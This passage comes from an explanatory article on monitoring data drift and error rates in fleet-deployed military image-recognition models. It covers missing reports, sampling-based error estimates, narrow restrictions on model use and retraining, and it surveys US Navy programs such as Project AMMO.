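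Radio silence and the loss of platforms have the same effect. Destroyed platforms are the worst case, because they may have been lost after misidentifying an air-defense vehicle, and their logs are gone. In a commentary on CIMSEC's *Future Tech* page, John Babick lists "Will it work when the satellite link drops?" among a destroyer officer's practical questions about onboard AI, and the same question applies to a fleet monitor.

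The monitor should show how many reports it expected from each area and how many arrived. In the example, the flag rate for the whole fleet could be between 0.8%, if none of the 2,000 missing inputs was flagged, and 20.8%, if all of them were. A display that showed this range would be much harder to misread than one that showed only "1%". A cluster of missing platforms is itself a reason to investigate.

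Late reports can cause a false alarm. If the 40 platforms reconnected after five days of silence, they would deliver 10,000 stored records at once and add about 100 flags to that day's count, even if they had met nothing unusual. Analysts should assign each record to the day of the observation and then recalculate the earlier days.

### Responding to a fleet alarm

The first step is to check for recent changes in software, thresholds, sensors and missions, which takes minutes and may explain the alarm. If no such change explains it, analysts need to label a random sample of both flagged and unflagged inputs.

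Suppose reviewers label 50 of the day's 150 flagged images and find 20 wrong answers (40%), then label 200 of the 9,850 unflagged images and find 12 (6%). The estimated error rate for the whole fleet is 1.5% × 40% + 98.5% × 6%, or about 6.5%, give or take 3 points. If the model had a 6% error rate in its last test, this estimate shows little sign of a general decline. The flagged images alone would have greatly overstated the fleet's error rate, but their 40% error rate is still a good reason to find out what they have in common.

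Labeling takes time and may have to wait for other intelligence. Where a mistake could kill someone, the commander should restrict the model's use before investigating. The restriction can be narrow, such as requiring a second sensor or a person's confirmation for one vehicle type in one area. Restricting the whole fleet after every alarm would let an opponent easily disable it with strange-looking decoys.

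Hodge and colleagues want developers to plan the response to an alert before deployment, including immediate actions, an assessment of the alert's impact, and steps to fix the problem. Nguyen and colleagues list retraining, a deeper audit, and a "shadow deployment" as possible responses. A shadow deployment can mean running a replacement model alongside the old one without acting on the replacement's answers. After any change, engineers have to retest the model, recalibrate its detector, and measure the normal number of flags again.

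Retraining one model on all the data can improve accuracy much less than training a separate version for each cause of drift. Hao and colleagues adapted a model to 16 kinds of image corruption plus clean images. Average accuracy was 38.7% without adaptation, 42.4% with one model adapted to all the data and 61.5% with a separate version for each cause. But the version adapted to fog scored only 26.8% on clean images, so a fleet with several versions would need a reliable way to choose between them.

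### Navy programs

The US Navy's Project AMMO comes close to this kind of monitoring. It began with software that unmanned vehicles use to detect mines and other underwater targets. Verdict (2024) reports that the Navy and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose five companies in 2022 to build a system for tracking, modifying and redeploying its models. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Fiddler Labs — AMMO*, one company supplied software that detects drift in data such as images and helps analysts find the cause. The companies demonstrated the prototype in secure government cloud systems.

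The published results concern speed. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that in a fall 2023 exercise, the new tools cut the time for a model update from six months to a few days. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) describes the project's expansion beyond mine countermeasures. Stone's *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Navy turned to one of the companies for help against Iranian mines, again mainly for speed. These accounts do not specify the drift monitor's delay or false alarm rate, or whether it uses flags computed on board.

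Other Navy projects have parts of the same loop. Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026) describes a sonar system built for rapid retraining, which the Navy and Lockheed Martin demonstrated in a large exercise that summer. A $25 million contract announced in October 2026 will put a camera and infrared system on five destroyers. Nexithon Technologies' *The Navy Bought Data Plumbing, Not Robots* (2026) reports that the system will send selected clips ashore for retraining. If it selects clips by novelty score, it should also send a random sample to reveal mistakes on ships that look familiar.
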